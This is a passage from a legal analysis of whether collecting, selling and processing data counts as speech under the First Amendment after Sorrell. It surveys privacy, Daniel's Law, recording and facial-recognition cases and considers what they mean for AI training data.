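*Boelter v. Hearst Communications* (2016) concerned magazine subscriber lists. Michigan barred businesses that sell or lend books, magazines, recordings or videos from disclosing what each customer bought or borrowed. A subscriber sued Hearst for selling information about her. A federal trial judge in New York treated the lists as commercial speech and upheld the law under the Central Hudson test, so *Sorrell* did not lead to stricter review here either. The Michigan law had an exception for marketing directly to customers,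 provided that the business told them they could opt out. Vermont's law had let nearly everyone except marketers use the data it covered, so it would be hard to argue that Michigan's law was as hostile to marketers.

In *ACA Connects v. Frey* (2020), trade groups for internet providers challenged a Maine law that required providers to get customers' consent before using, selling or sharing personal information such as browsing history. The law did not cover Google, Facebook or other websites that collect similar data, so the groups had a plausible argument that it was speaker-based. The federal trial judge nevertheless applied the Central Hudson test and refused to strike down the law. Butler and colleagues list this as a ruling "upholding" the law, which slightly overstates it, because the judge ruled on the pleadings, before either side had presented evidence. The trade groups dropped the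 case in 2022.

The brief also cites rulings from Massachusetts and Minnesota that upheld the federal Video Privacy Protection Act, which limits disclosure of what people watch. These cases show that trial judges in several parts of the country have used the same reasoning, but an advocate picked them, so they don't show how often courts uphold privacy laws.

That reasoning is vulnerable because a subscriber list, which does not advertise anything or propose a sale, counts as commercial speech only under the wider definition based on economic interests. Courts have disagreed for decades about how broadly that definition applies. A judge who requires something closer to an advertisement will conclude that selling the list is ordinary speech, and *Reed* then becomes a serious problem for the state.

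### Limits on using children's data

A 2023 ruling in *NetChoice v. Bonta* took the information-as-speech statement further than any of these cases. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act limited how online businesses could collect, sell, share and keep children's personal information, and restricted using it beyond the purpose they collected it for. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, sued.

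California argued that these limits regulated business conduct. Federal trial judge Beth Labson Freeman rejected that argument, relying on *Sorrell* and its statement that information is speech. She concluded that the act restricted speech because it limited the availability and use of information for some speakers and some purposes. Vermont's law fits that description, but so would an internal rule about which of a company's departments may open a customer file, and it is much less obvious that such a rule restricts speech.

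But Freeman needed only intermediate scrutiny, not strict scrutiny, to block the act, as Friel (2024) notes in *Privacy Assessment Overreach?*. She found that California had not shown a close enough fit between the limits on data and the harms to children it described. The evidence therefore mattered at least as much as the decision to treat the data as speech.

The ruling is also weak precedent. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld the injunction only against the act's requirement to assess and report on harmful content. It sent the remaining issues back to the trial court, according to Privacy World's *Constitutional Overreach of Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), so it did not endorse what Freeman had said about using data.

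### Home addresses in New Jersey

The most closely watched case is *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform*, over New Jersey's Daniel's Law. In 2020 a disgruntled lawyer found Judge Esther Salas's home address online, went there to kill her, fatally shot her son Daniel and critically wounded her husband.

Under the law that followed, judges, prosecutors, police officers, child-protection investigators and family members living with them can tell a company to stop disclosing their home addresses and unlisted phone numbers. A company that still discloses them after ten business days owes at least $1,000 for each violation. The Third Circuit explained in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2025) that "disclose" includes making the information available in a database, even if nobody searches it.

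Atlas sells a service that helps people send these notices. About 19,000 subscribers assigned their claims to Atlas, which sued dozens of companies. A company that ignored all of those subscribers' notices would owe at least $19 million, at $1,000 per notice. The defendants therefore had good reason to challenge the law on its face instead of arguing over individual addresses.

The trial judge, Harvey Bartle, rejected the facial challenge in November 2024. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's later opinion in the case, *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (Pierre-Louis, 2026), Bartle held that Daniel's Law regulates speech based on its content, which would ordinarily lead to strict scrutiny. But he classified the law as a privacy statute and applied a test from *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989) instead.

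In *Florida Star*, a newspaper published a rape victim's name after finding it in a police report in the sheriff's pressroom. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper, saying that a state may punish the publication of truthful, lawfully obtained information about a matter of public significance only to serve an interest "of the highest order." This test is demanding, but it lets a judge ask whether the public has any stake in the particular fact. Strict scrutiny after *Reed* begins with the law's wording, so the difference between a politician's voting record and a police officer's street address matters less.

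Bartle found that the law doesn't regulate commercial speech, according to Midpage's case summary of *Atlas Data Privacy Corporation v. Civil Data Research* (2024). His ruling gives courts a second way to uphold privacy laws if they stop treating sales of data as commercial speech.

Daniel's Law did not specify whether a company had to be at fault before it owed ordinary damages. In *Florida Star*, the Supreme Court had objected to a law that imposed liability no matter how careful the publisher was, and Bartle thought that liability without fault would probably be unconstitutional. He avoided the problem by reading Daniel's Law to require negligence.

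On appeal, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, was not sure that he could do that. In September 2025 it asked the New Jersey Supreme Court what mental state the law requires. Judge Stephanos Bibas wrote that the law restricts the companies' speech, but he did not cite *Sorrell* or decide the level of review. He noted that a content-based law may get something milder than strict scrutiny if there is "no realistic possibility that official suppression of ideas is afoot," which would fit a law about street addresses fairly well. But he warned that the law might fail under either standard if it punished companies that were not at fault. With only ten business days to respond, companies might take down more than the law required.

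In August 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously held that the law requires no particular mental state for actual damages. Justice Fabiana Pierre-Louis noted that the next subsection requires willful or reckless conduct for punitive damages. The 2020 version also contained a "reasonable person" standard, which lawmakers deleted in 2022. She refused to restore it and left the constitutional question to the Third Circuit.

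First Amendment experts quoted in Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* thought the decision had probably doomed the law. They may be right, given what Bibas wrote, but he had also suggested that Daniel's Law might be the rare speech regulation that discourages little lawful speech, because companies can easily tell what the law covers. The Third Circuit was still considering the appeal in September 2026, when it refused to pause the exchange of evidence in the trial court, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*.

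If courts strike down the law because it lacks a fault requirement, the ruling will do little to settle whether data is speech. New Jersey could respond by restoring the words it deleted in 2022.

Challenges to Daniel's Law from people with stronger speech claims have failed so far. In *Charles Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick* (Patterson, 2025), the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled against a journalist who had used a records request to learn the address of the city's police director, who lived far from New Brunswick. The journalist could still report which town the director lived in. *New Jersey Daniel's Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal trial court upheld the law as applied to political fundraising companies, while accepting that it regulated political speech.

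### Two appeals decisions from 2026

West Virginia's version of Daniel's Law fared worse. It let officials sue anyone who disclosed the officials' home addresses or unlisted numbers when a reasonable person would expect harassment or harm to follow. A retired officer and others sued Whitepages and several other companies. In August 2025 Judge Michael Urbanski held that the law was content-based and failed strict scrutiny, in a ruling excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting officials, but held that the law failed because it lacked "any mechanism, such as a notice requirement or knowledge element," to narrow it (quoted on LexBlog).

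The Fourth Circuit, which covers West Virginia, agreed in October 2026. *Court strikes down West Virginia law* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the judges found the law content-based and thought it made data brokers liable in too many situations. They also described it as notably different from similar laws in more than a dozen other states. West Virginia's law let an official sue without first asking the company to take the address down. New Jersey's law requires that request, so it may survive even if the Third Circuit is persuaded by the Fourth Circuit's reasoning.

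The Fourth Circuit could reach this result without a new theory of data. It said the trial court had applied "well-established" First Amendment principles, according to Law360's *4th Circuit Says W.Va. Daniel's Law Is Unconstitutional*. *Florida Star* shows that publishing a true fact to anyone who searches for it counted as speech long before *Sorrell*.

Free speech claims can also protect privacy, as the Second Circuit's August 2026 ruling on food delivery apps shows. New York City had required apps such as DoorDash to share customers' personal information, including email and home addresses, with restaurants. A federal trial judge ruled in 2024 that this violated the First Amendment. The Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief against the city, reports that the appeals court declared the law unconstitutional (WLF 2026). If handing over customer data is speech, forcing a company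 to hand it over is compelled speech. Privacy advocates who want data to fall outside the First Amendment would give up this argument against forced disclosure.

### What decided the cases

The table covers the main rulings since *Sorrell* on laws that restrict data.

| Case | What the law restricts | Level of review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *King* (2012) | Old unfavorable information in background reports | Central Hudson test | Upheld |
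| *Boelter* (2016) | Disclosure of what customers read, watch or listen to | Central Hudson test | Upheld |
| *ACA Connects* (2020) | Internet providers' use, sale and sharing of customer data | Central Hudson test | Survived an early challenge |
| *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2023) | Collection, sharing and use of children's data | Intermediate scrutiny | Blocked; appeals court sent the data limits back |
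| *Atlas* (2024) | Disclosure of officials' addresses and phone numbers after notice | *Florida Star* test | Upheld by the trial court; appeal pending |
| *Jackson v. Whitepages* (2025, affirmed 2026) | Similar disclosures, without notice | Strict scrutiny | Struck down |

None of these courts held that the First Amendment did not apply. Even the judge in Maine went on to apply the Central Hudson test, although the First Circuit had once compared prescription data to beef jerky. So these courts have not adopted the narrow reading's main claim, that general privacy laws fall outside the First Amendment. The broad reading has done better on whether the First Amendment applies, but most of these judges did not have to choose between the two, because a judge who thinks a law passes the Central Hudson test has little reason to discuss at length whether the data is speech.

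Courts have been much less receptive to the broad reading's supposed consequences. The laws in *King*, *Boelter* and *ACA Connects* all named a type of data, which should have led automatically to strict scrutiny under that reading, but none of the courts applied it. The audience for the data seems to have mattered more. When one company supplied information to another for a business decision, judges treated the transfer as commercial speech of little public interest. When a law kept facts from the general public, as the Daniel's Laws do, judges applied tests designed for publishers.

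After that, the cases depended on how well each law fit its purpose. West Virginia had a compelling interest but lost because its law applied to companies that had no warning. California lost in 2023 because it could not connect its limits on data to the harms it was worried about. These are problems of drafting and evidence, which a legislature can address.

A rule about AI training data could fall on either side of this line. Suppose a state barred hospitals from selling identifiable patient records to AI developers without consent. The sales would closely resemble those in *King* and *Boelter*, and the state could probably defend the rule under the Central Hudson test. The rule would be harder to defend if it let everyone else buy the records and lawmakers had said they disliked what chatbots tell people about medicine, which would be close to what Vermont did.

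### Has Sorrell endangered privacy law?

Bhagwat feared that privacy rules would rarely survive strict scrutiny after Sorrell, according to Hans's account of his 2012 article, whose subtitle includes "the Death of Privacy". Bhagwat proposed treating personal data as less important to democratic debate than other speech, and reviewing laws about it less strictly. Jane Bambauer, who thinks data should count as speech, was far less worried about the consequences.

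Trial courts have mostly done what Bhagwat recommended. The judge in *King* made much the same point when he said, citing *Dun & Bradstreet*, that background reports add little to public dialogue. So far, the prediction that *Sorrell* would destroy privacy law has been too pessimistic.

Hans warned in 2021 that the Supreme Court had moved "perilously close" to making privacy laws nearly impossible to write. Hans was most worried by *Reed*, and pointed out that the justices had not reviewed any privacy law on free speech grounds since *Sorrell*. The essay also cites a 2019 memo in which lawyers at Mayer Brown told a software trade group that California's general consumer privacy law could not pass even intermediate scrutiny. That law is still in force, but this is only weak evidence that it would survive a challenge, since a law can stand for years because nobody has brought the right case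 against it.

The favorable rulings are also weaker precedent than one might expect from their number. *King*, *Boelter* and *ACA Connects* all came from trial courts, whose decisions do not bind other judges. *Trans Union* is an appeals decision, but it predates both *Sorrell* and *Reed*. The Fourth Circuit ruled against a privacy law, and its decision binds federal trial courts in five states. If the Third Circuit also applies strict scrutiny, data brokers will have two recent appeals decisions to cite when they challenge laws elsewhere. Hans's warning therefore looks more accurate now than Bhagwat's, though mainly for laws that keep information from the public.

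Hans also argued that a privacy law could survive strict scrutiny because the need for privacy has become so strong. The Daniel's Law cases support him on only one part of that test, which is whether the state has a compelling interest. The companies in New Jersey conceded that the state did, and Urbanski found the same in West Virginia. But both laws responded to violence against officials and their families. A state that wants to stop a retailer from selling shopping histories would have a harder time showing a compelling interest, and would still have to show that no narrower rule would work.

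Almost all of these rulings concern information that leaves the company holding it. An AI developer that trains a model on a dataset it already has might not disclose the data to anyone, so neither the rulings on sales nor those on publication quite fit. Freeman's 2023 opinion is the closest precedent here for treating a limit on such internal use as a restriction on speech, but the Ninth Circuit did not adopt it.

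## Gathering and processing information as speech

"Creation" in Kennedy's sentence refers to steps taken before anyone sells or discloses information, such as taking a photograph, filling a sample bottle or calculating a measurement. Since *Sorrell*, appeals courts have ruled mainly on gathering information, usually with a camera or recorder. Fewer rulings deal with processing, where software turns existing data into something new.

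### Environmental data in Wyoming

The Tenth Circuit's *Western Watersheds Project v. Michael* (2017) applied Kennedy's sentence more literally than most decisions. It concerned Wyoming's laws on "resource data," meaning data about land, water, air, plants or animals. In 2015 Wyoming began punishing people who entered open land without permission to collect such data, if they gave it to a government agency or meant to. Agencies had to delete any data they received this way and could not consider it in their decisions, restrictions that a trespassing law does not obviously need.

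Advocacy groups sued, and in 2016 the legislature dropped the requirement that collectors submit their data to an agency or intend to do so. The provision the appeals court reviewed applied to anyone who crossed private land without permission and then collected resource data on neighboring land, even if that land was public. "Collecting" meant taking a sample or photograph, or preserving information in any other form, and also recording the location. A first offense carried up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine, compared with six months and $750 for ordinary trespass.

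The groups needed location data for their work. One reported water quality and GPS coordinates to the state's environmental department. Another had sent federal officials location-tagged photographs to support a request to list a species as endangered.

The trial judge dismissed the case, reasoning that nobody has a right to speak on someone else's property. Judge Carlos Lucero, writing for the appeals court, rejected this reasoning because Wyoming already punished trespass, and the extra penalty depended on what a person did afterward on public land. He therefore asked whether collecting data there was speech and, quoting Kennedy's sentence, concluded that it was "the protected creation of speech." Otherwise, he reasoned, a government could avoid the First Amendment's limits on restricting speech by restricting its creation instead.

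Lucero was less sure about water samples, which he said were further from pure speech. But the law applied to samples only if the collector also recorded where they came from, and the groups needed that record for their advocacy. So the court relied on the written record in the one part of the case where the argument depended mostly on the word "creation".

The main obstacle to this reasoning was *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), in which the Supreme Court rejected a citizen's argument that a ban on travel to Cuba kept Americans from learning about the country. The Court observed that clever lawyers could describe almost any restriction on action as a reduction in the flow of data. Lucero accepted that *Zemel* might defeat a challenge to an ordinary trespass law, but he thought Wyoming's law was more like a ban on traveling to Cuba to write about it. He left the trial judge to decide how strictly to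 review the law and whether it survived that review.

### Recording police officers and employers

Illinois once made it a crime to record the sound of any conversation, even one that was not private, without the consent of everyone in it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wanted to openly record police officers working in public. In *ACLU v. Alvarez*, the Seventh Circuit (2012) voted 2–1 to order the trial judge to block the law as applied to these recordings. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, Judge Diane Sykes held that the law called for heightened scrutiny.

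Sykes reasoned that a right to publish a recording would do little good if the state could forbid people to make it. Later opinions repeatedly quote this passage. Her argument protects recording done in order to publish, so it doesn't depend on all information being speech.

The ruling is also narrower than its reasoning. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Updating eavesdropping* points out that the court repeatedly said the case did not involve private conversations or secret recording. Judge Richard Posner dissented, arguing that the majority's view had no basis in the text or original understanding of the First Amendment and gave too little weight to the privacy of the people recorded. The Harvard Law Review's comment *American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois v. Alvarez* (2013) notes that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2012.

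The Fourth Circuit's *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. North Carolina Farm Bureau* (2023) extended protection to secret recording on private property. PETA, an animal-rights group, wanted to send investigators to take jobs at workplaces such as animal laboratories, film there secretly and publish what they found. A 2015 North Carolina law let employers sue over such conduct and collect $5,000 for each day of violation. The law covered employees who took a job for a purpose other than employment, copied documents or made recordings, and then used them disloyally. It also covered leaving an unattended camera on the premises and "substantially" interfering with the owner's property.

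Judge Henry Floyd relied on *Sorrell*. He wrote that if the First Amendment has any force, creating information deserves as much protection as disseminating it. He also cited the ink comparison to support a right to gather information before speaking.

But much of the North Carolina law applied only when someone did more than create information. Under the provisions on documents and recordings, an undercover employee could copy and film as much as she liked if she kept the results to herself. She became liable when she used them against her employer, for instance by publishing a critical article. A flattering article would hardly have been disloyal, so Floyd found that these provisions discriminated by viewpoint, much as Vermont's law had. A court could have reached that result without addressing the creation of information.

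The ban on unattended cameras, by contrast, punished recording regardless of what the employee did with the footage. Floyd read the ban as applying only to employees, which would make it speaker-based. He held that it failed even intermediate scrutiny because the state had produced no evidence that it had first tried existing laws or narrower ones.

The trial judge had held that all recording is speech, but Floyd also refused to go that far. He asked whether the First Amendment would cover hiding a camera in a chief executive's office or photographing documents to obtain trade secrets, and left both questions open. He held only that it protects recording in an employer's nonpublic areas as part of newsgathering. If creating information were always speech, he could easily have answered that the First Amendment applies in both cases.

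Judge Allison Rushing pointed out in dissent that a person can use a secret recording disloyally without criticizing the employer, by launching a competing product or stealing customers. Like Justice Stevens in *Bartnicki*, she thought using information is not the same as speaking. She also thought the same court had already settled the matter in *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* in 1999. ABC reporters had taken jobs at a grocery chain and secretly filmed how it handled meat, and the court let the chain sue them for trespass and disloyalty without applying First Amendment review. The majority answered that North Carolina's highest court had since rejected the broad duty of loyalty on which *Food Lion* relied, so the new law did not simply restate an old rule.

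The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in October 2023, according to the ABA Journal.

### Drones in Texas

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, took a more skeptical view a few months later. Texas had made it a crime to photograph a person or private property from a drone with intent to conduct surveillance. The law had at least 21 exemptions, including one for professors doing academic work, but none for the press. Separate provisions banned flying a drone below 400 feet over prisons, sports venues and sites such as refineries. In 2018 a police officer told a newspaper photographer that he had broken state law by photographing an apartment fire from a drone, and that publishing the pictures would break it again.

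A trial judge struck down both sets of rules, but Judge Don Willett reversed that decision in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2024). He wrote that the limits on flying had nothing to do with speech and therefore fell outside the First Amendment. Drones often carry cameras, but the Supreme Court had already rejected in *Zemel* the argument that a restriction on movement becomes a restriction on speech because it stops someone from seeing something.

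Willett treated the surveillance rules differently, holding that any restriction on filming deserves at least some First Amendment review. He applied intermediate scrutiny because the rules concerned how someone took a picture, not what it showed. A photographer could lawfully take the same picture from a helicopter or a tall ladder. He upheld the rules because Texas had a substantial interest in protecting people from small, quiet cameras that can film where an ordinary photographer can't.

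He never cited *Sorrell*, although the exemption for professors resembles Vermont's law, which let universities use data that marketers could not. His explanation for why the exemption did not lead to strict scrutiny suggests how he might have distinguished *Sorrell*. Texas treated some photographers differently from others, but not based on the content of their photographs.

The appeals courts disagree most about laws that seem to have nothing to do with information. Willett put the flight limits outside the First Amendment, and the Tenth Circuit suggested that an ordinary trespass law might also fall outside it. The Fourth Circuit reasoned instead that a law against breaking and entering may well restrict newsgathering but is valid because the interest in protecting homes is so strong. Either approach lets a state punish a burglar who carries a camera. The choice matters a great deal when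 a law is newer or its purpose is weaker, because once the First Amendment applies, the state needs evidence, which North Carolina lacked.

### From photographs to faceprints

Clearview AI sells a facial recognition service to customers that include the police. Lawsuits in Illinois challenged how it built the service, so the judges had to consider data processing directly. Based on the plaintiffs' allegations and a summary by the law firm Willkie in *BIPA claims based on photographs survives motion to dismiss* (2021), the process works like this:

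1. Clearview copies photographs of people from public websites. The plaintiffs said it had collected more than three billion.
2. Software scans the geometry of each face and takes specific measurements of its features.
3. Clearview stores these measurements as a numerical "faceprint" in a searchable database.
4. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the software searches the database to identify them.

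The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires a company to get people's consent before collecting their faceprints, fingerprints or similar measurements. The legislature explained that a person can replace a stolen Social Security number but not a face. The act does not cover photographs themselves, so Clearview would not have violated it by collecting photographs alone.

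The ACLU and other groups sued in state court. Clearview asked Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected its work. She refused in August 2021. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief against Clearview, quotes her as saying that faceprinting "involves expression and its predicates" and therefore gets some protection. She applied intermediate scrutiny and concluded that the consent requirement went no further than necessary, because it returned control of the data to the people whose identities were at risk. Clearview complained that the act would hurt its business, but Meyerson thought this was the company's own fault for creating billions of faceprints without checking whether this was legal everywhere. The parties settled in May 2022, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Clearview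 AI lawsuit*.

Meanwhile, federal judges had combined many similar suits into *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2022), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Clearview quoted Kennedy's sentence and argued that capturing and analyzing faceprints from public pictures was protected speech. The plaintiffs replied that extracting facial measurements was conduct.

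Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman accepted neither position completely. She wrote that Clearview collected and republished public photographs but also harvested biometric data that was not public, which she called additional conduct. She concluded that the process mixed speech with other elements, and she applied a form of intermediate scrutiny from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. The act passed the test because it served an important interest in protecting sensitive data, did not target a viewpoint or a whole topic of debate, and still let people share their biometric data if they wished.

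Both rulings came at a stage before trial when a judge must treat the plaintiffs' factual claims as true and decide only whether the case can continue. Coleman also began by presuming that state laws are constitutional, which is odd in a free speech case because the government usually has to justify its law under heightened scrutiny.

Coleman never said which parts of the process were speech. Her word "harvest" suggests that the faceprints were already in the photographs, but Clearview's software calculated numbers that nobody had written down before. If creating information is speech, these calculations seem to qualify. Meyerson's word "predicates" is more helpful because it describes faceprinting as a step toward telling customers who the person in a picture probably is. This resembles the reasoning in *Alvarez*, except that the speech is a company's report to a paying customer instead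 of a broadcast.

The distinction made little practical difference because both judges applied intermediate scrutiny. Clearview got some First Amendment review by invoking speech, but not strict scrutiny. EFF thought intermediate scrutiny was right because faceprints do not address a matter of public concern and Clearview's purposes were purely commercial. Trial courts used similar reasoning for background reports and subscriber lists.

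### Maps without a surveyor's license

Two disputes over maps raise the same problem in a less alarming setting. In *Vizaline v. Tracy* (2020), a Mississippi company took written descriptions of property boundaries from records, used software to draw them as lines on satellite photographs, and sold the results to banks. The state board that licenses surveyors accused it of surveying without a license. A federal trial judge dismissed the company's First Amendment claim, reasoning that licensing rules affect speech only incidentally.

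The Fifth Circuit reversed because the Supreme Court had rejected, in 2018, the idea that speech loses protection merely because a professional is speaking. A judge therefore could not reject the claim by calling the rule an occupational license. The appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the state was regulating speech or conduct, and did not itself decide whether drawing the maps was speech.

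In *360 Virtual Drone Services v. Ritter* (2024), a drone photographer in North Carolina wanted to combine aerial pictures into maps and models that customers could use to take measurements. The state's licensing board told him he needed a surveyor's license. The Fourth Circuit upheld the requirement. It treated the licensing system as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally, and applied a relaxed form of intermediate scrutiny.

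About 15 months earlier, the same court had put creating information on the same level as disseminating it. The two rulings are compatible if PETA was protected because it planned to publish news and the law disfavored critics. They are much harder to reconcile if PETA was protected simply because its investigators were producing information, since the photographer was doing that too.

*Chiles* has since made the surveying decision easier to challenge. The photographer could sell an ordinary aerial picture without a license, but not one that gave customers reliable measurements, so the requirement depended partly on the information the image conveyed. The state's best answer is that people rely on these measurements to build fences and buy land, and that licensing checks competence. That answer is stronger for maps presented as showing legal boundaries than for a model that helps a contractor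 estimate the size of a gravel pile.

### Bambauer's test

Jane Bambauer's *Is Data Speech?* (2014) argues that when it is unclear whether the First Amendment covers an activity, judges should ask why the state is regulating it. If the purpose is to interfere with the creation of knowledge, they should apply First Amendment review. Under this test, judges do not need to ask whether a camera or a computer is expressive.

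She reasons that people form opinions from what they learn, so a government that controls what they can learn also influences what they think. She also argues that lawmakers worry about data because of what people might find out from it. Her conclusion, that data is for practical purposes speech in privacy disputes, concerns only whether the First Amendment covers data.

Bambauer's test handles *Zemel* better than Kennedy's statement that creating information is speech. If that is always true, every rule that keeps a curious person out of a building needs a First Amendment justification. Bambauer would ask whether the state was trying to keep people ignorant. Most such rules would pass easily, and so would a travel ban adopted for foreign policy reasons, as in *Zemel*. Wyoming's 2015 law would face review because it required agencies to delete what they had learned.

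A serious objection is that the test still covers many ordinary laws. Bans on wiretapping and peeping through bedroom windows exist to stop someone from finding something out. Bambauer can reply that these laws are well justified and would survive, much as the Fourth Circuit said of laws against breaking and entering. But a law can fail review even when the state has a good reason for it. North Carolina lost partly because its legislature had not gathered evidence about alternatives, and many older privacy laws may have equally thin legislative records. Breyer had this worry about *Sorrell*, and Bambauer's theory does not remove it.

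Rushing's dissent suggests another reply, that people often gather information to act rather than to speak. An employee who copies a customer list to steal the customers has learned something, but the law objects to the theft. Bambauer's focus on motive supports this reply, since a state can say that it is targeting the harm and not the knowledge. But lawmakers often target both. Illinois was worried that criminals might steal faceprints and use them to impersonate people, which has nothing to do with forming opinions. But police can also use faceprints to identify who attended a protest, and lawmakers who want to prevent that are trying to keep the police from learning a fact.

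Courts are also wary of judging laws by their motives. In *O'Brien*, the case that Coleman applied to Clearview, the Supreme Court refused to strike down a law over its legislators' alleged motives. Judges will use a legislature's stated purposes as evidence, as the Court did in *Sorrell*, but Vermont was unusually frank about its purposes. A more careful legislature could describe the same law as a measure for security or fair dealing.

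Bambauer and Eugene Volokh supported Clearview in the state case with a brief, and the ACLU's *Plaintiffs' Surreply to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* responds to it. Meyerson's ruling was a partial success for their side because she agreed that the First Amendment applied. It also shows that First Amendment coverage can give a company little protection when the state has a plausible privacy interest and the law allows the activity with consent.

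### When creating information counts as speech

The claim to First Amendment protection is strongest when people gather information in order to say something. The Wyoming groups wrote reports, the ACLU planned to publish its recordings, and PETA wanted to expose laboratories. Clearview had a weaker claim because it processed faces to answer private questions from customers. The claim would be weakest for a company that processes data only to make its own decisions and tells nobody the result, but none of these cases involved such a company. Training an AI model is hard to place on this scale because training conveys nothing to anyone, but the finished model may later produce a great deal of text.

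It also matters whether a law applies because someone obtained information or because of the method they used. Suppose two people cross a Wyoming ranch without permission to reach a public meadow, where one has a picnic and the other records where she sees birds. Only the second would have faced the heavier penalty. By contrast, two people who fly drones over a Texas prison break the same rule even if only one of the drones has a camera. Willett therefore reviewed the surveillance rules, which apply only when someone takes a picture, but not the flight limits. The surveillance rules got only intermediate scrutiny because they left people free to take the same picture in another way.

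The Illinois act falls between these examples. It names a type of information but forbids companies only from collecting it without consent. The surveying rules similarly restrict who may produce certain measurements, but not who may have them.

A law that applies to everyone is easier to defend, although courts disagree about why. The Tenth Circuit's view is that a general trespass law might not raise a First Amendment question. The Fourth Circuit would still review a general law when a state applies it to speech, but would be more likely to uphold it. Floyd compared a rule requiring a license to use a megaphone in a park with one requiring a license for any noise above a certain volume. Both can silence the same speaker, but the noise rule is much easier to explain as an attempt to keep the park quiet.

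Judges do not accept that a law is general just because the state describes it that way, though. North Carolina described its statute as a generally applicable protection for property, but two parts of it applied only to employees who had taken the job for a purpose other than employment and then used company documents or recordings disloyally. Neither part applied to an employee who went undercover and then praised her employer.

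## Laws aimed at speech and laws that burden it incidentally

Vermont argued in *Sorrell* that its law regulated commerce and burdened speech only incidentally. It lost because Justice Kennedy concluded that the law was aimed at speech, but he accepted that a law aimed at commerce or conduct may burden speech incidentally. Antitrust law, for example, forbids some agreements between companies even though companies make agreements with words. Even if a judge accepts that building an AI model involves speech, a state can still distinguish its law from Vermont's by showing that it is aimed at commerce or conduct.

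### Four signs that a law targets speech

In *Sorrell*, the Supreme Court relied on four kinds of evidence:

- Distinctions on the face of the law: the text burdens a particular kind of speech or speaker. Vermont's named marketing and drug manufacturers.
- Exceptions by purpose: people may do the restricted thing if they plan to say something else. Vermont let them buy the records to send certain educational messages.
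- Hostile findings: lawmakers put their disagreement with a message on record. Vermont's wrote that drug marketing often conflicted with the state's goals.
- Practical effect: the burden falls on one group of speakers. Drug manufacturers were nearly the only companies paying for the data.

Kennedy did not say how many of these a challenger needs. He started with the text and treated the findings and the sales figures as confirmation, writing that they dispelled "any doubt." He also said that a burden based on content and speaker was sufficient for heightened scrutiny, which suggests that the text alone can be enough. A bad purpose can be enough too, since the parade permit law in his example is neutrally worded. He gave no example of a law that fails only because of its practical effect, which makes sense because most regulations fall hardest on one industry. A rule about disposing of printing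 chemicals, for example, mainly affects printers but is not censorship.

Kennedy also wrote that much valuable speech has an economic motive, so an AI developer does not lose protection by working for profit. He treated financial burdens as burdens on speech too, citing a case about a New York law that diverted what criminals earned from books about their crimes. A costly legal duty can therefore burden speech even if it leaves the developer free to say anything.

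But all four signs matter only if the law restricts expression. Appeals courts applying *Sorrell* have spent much of their effort deciding whether a law does.

### Free samples

In *Nicopure Labs v. FDA* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld a ban on giving away free e-cigarettes. The industry argued that samples were expressive because smokers learned from them about flavors and how well a device worked. This would be a good argument if every way of disseminating information were speech, since people learn a lot about a product by trying it.

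The judges called the argument "extraordinary" because it would turn every commercial transaction into speech. A guest learns from a hotel stay whether to come back, and a family learns from a bowl of cereal whether they like it, but that doesn't make hotel and food regulations speech restrictions. The ban was meant to keep children from getting the samples. Manufacturers could still describe their products and sell sample kits, and shops could let customers touch and smell the goods. The court also compared the ban to a price regulation, since it only stopped companies from charging zero.

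Once the court classified the ban as a rule about conduct, the ban's exceptions hardly mattered. The same statute let companies hand out free chewing tobacco at some adults-only facilities. In a speech case, the industry could have called this favoritism, but here the government needed only a rational reason for the difference. The judges found several, including that e-cigarettes are "discreet and trendy in a way that chewing tobacco is not."

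The classification was open to dispute. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged that in 2012 the Sixth Circuit had grouped a ban on free tobacco samples with restrictions on branded T-shirts and sponsored events, and had reviewed them all as limits on marketing. The Sixth Circuit still upheld the sample ban, because the government had overwhelming evidence that samples reached young people. With evidence that strong, a state can defend a law even if a court rejects its argument that the law regulates conduct rather than speech.

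### Speech as evidence

The e-cigarette companies also challenged a rule barring them from marketing a product as safer than other tobacco products until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed the evidence. This rule plainly concerned what companies said. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless held that the agency may use a seller's claims to decide how to classify a product. For example, the government can regulate a beach ball as a lifesaving device if a company sells it as one.

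The court added that the rule would also survive the Central Hudson test, and that *Sorrell* did not change this. Vermont had kept truthful sales pitches from experienced doctors, while the e-cigarette claims would reach ordinary people, including teenagers, who were deciding whether to use an addictive product. Manufacturers could make a claim once they had proved it. The industry had not identified any other seller who could make the same claim without approval, so the rule did not favor one side as Vermont's law had.

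Federal prosecutors relied on a similar theory in *United States v. Caronia* and lost on appeal. Alfred Caronia, a drug salesman, promoted the narcolepsy drug Xyrem to a doctor for uses the FDA had not approved. Doctors may lawfully prescribe drugs for such "off-label" uses, but a jury convicted Caronia of conspiring to introduce a misbranded drug into commerce. On appeal, the government said it had not prosecuted him for speaking. It argued that his sales talk was only evidence of the use he intended for the drug, and that the drug was misbranded because its label gave no directions for that use.

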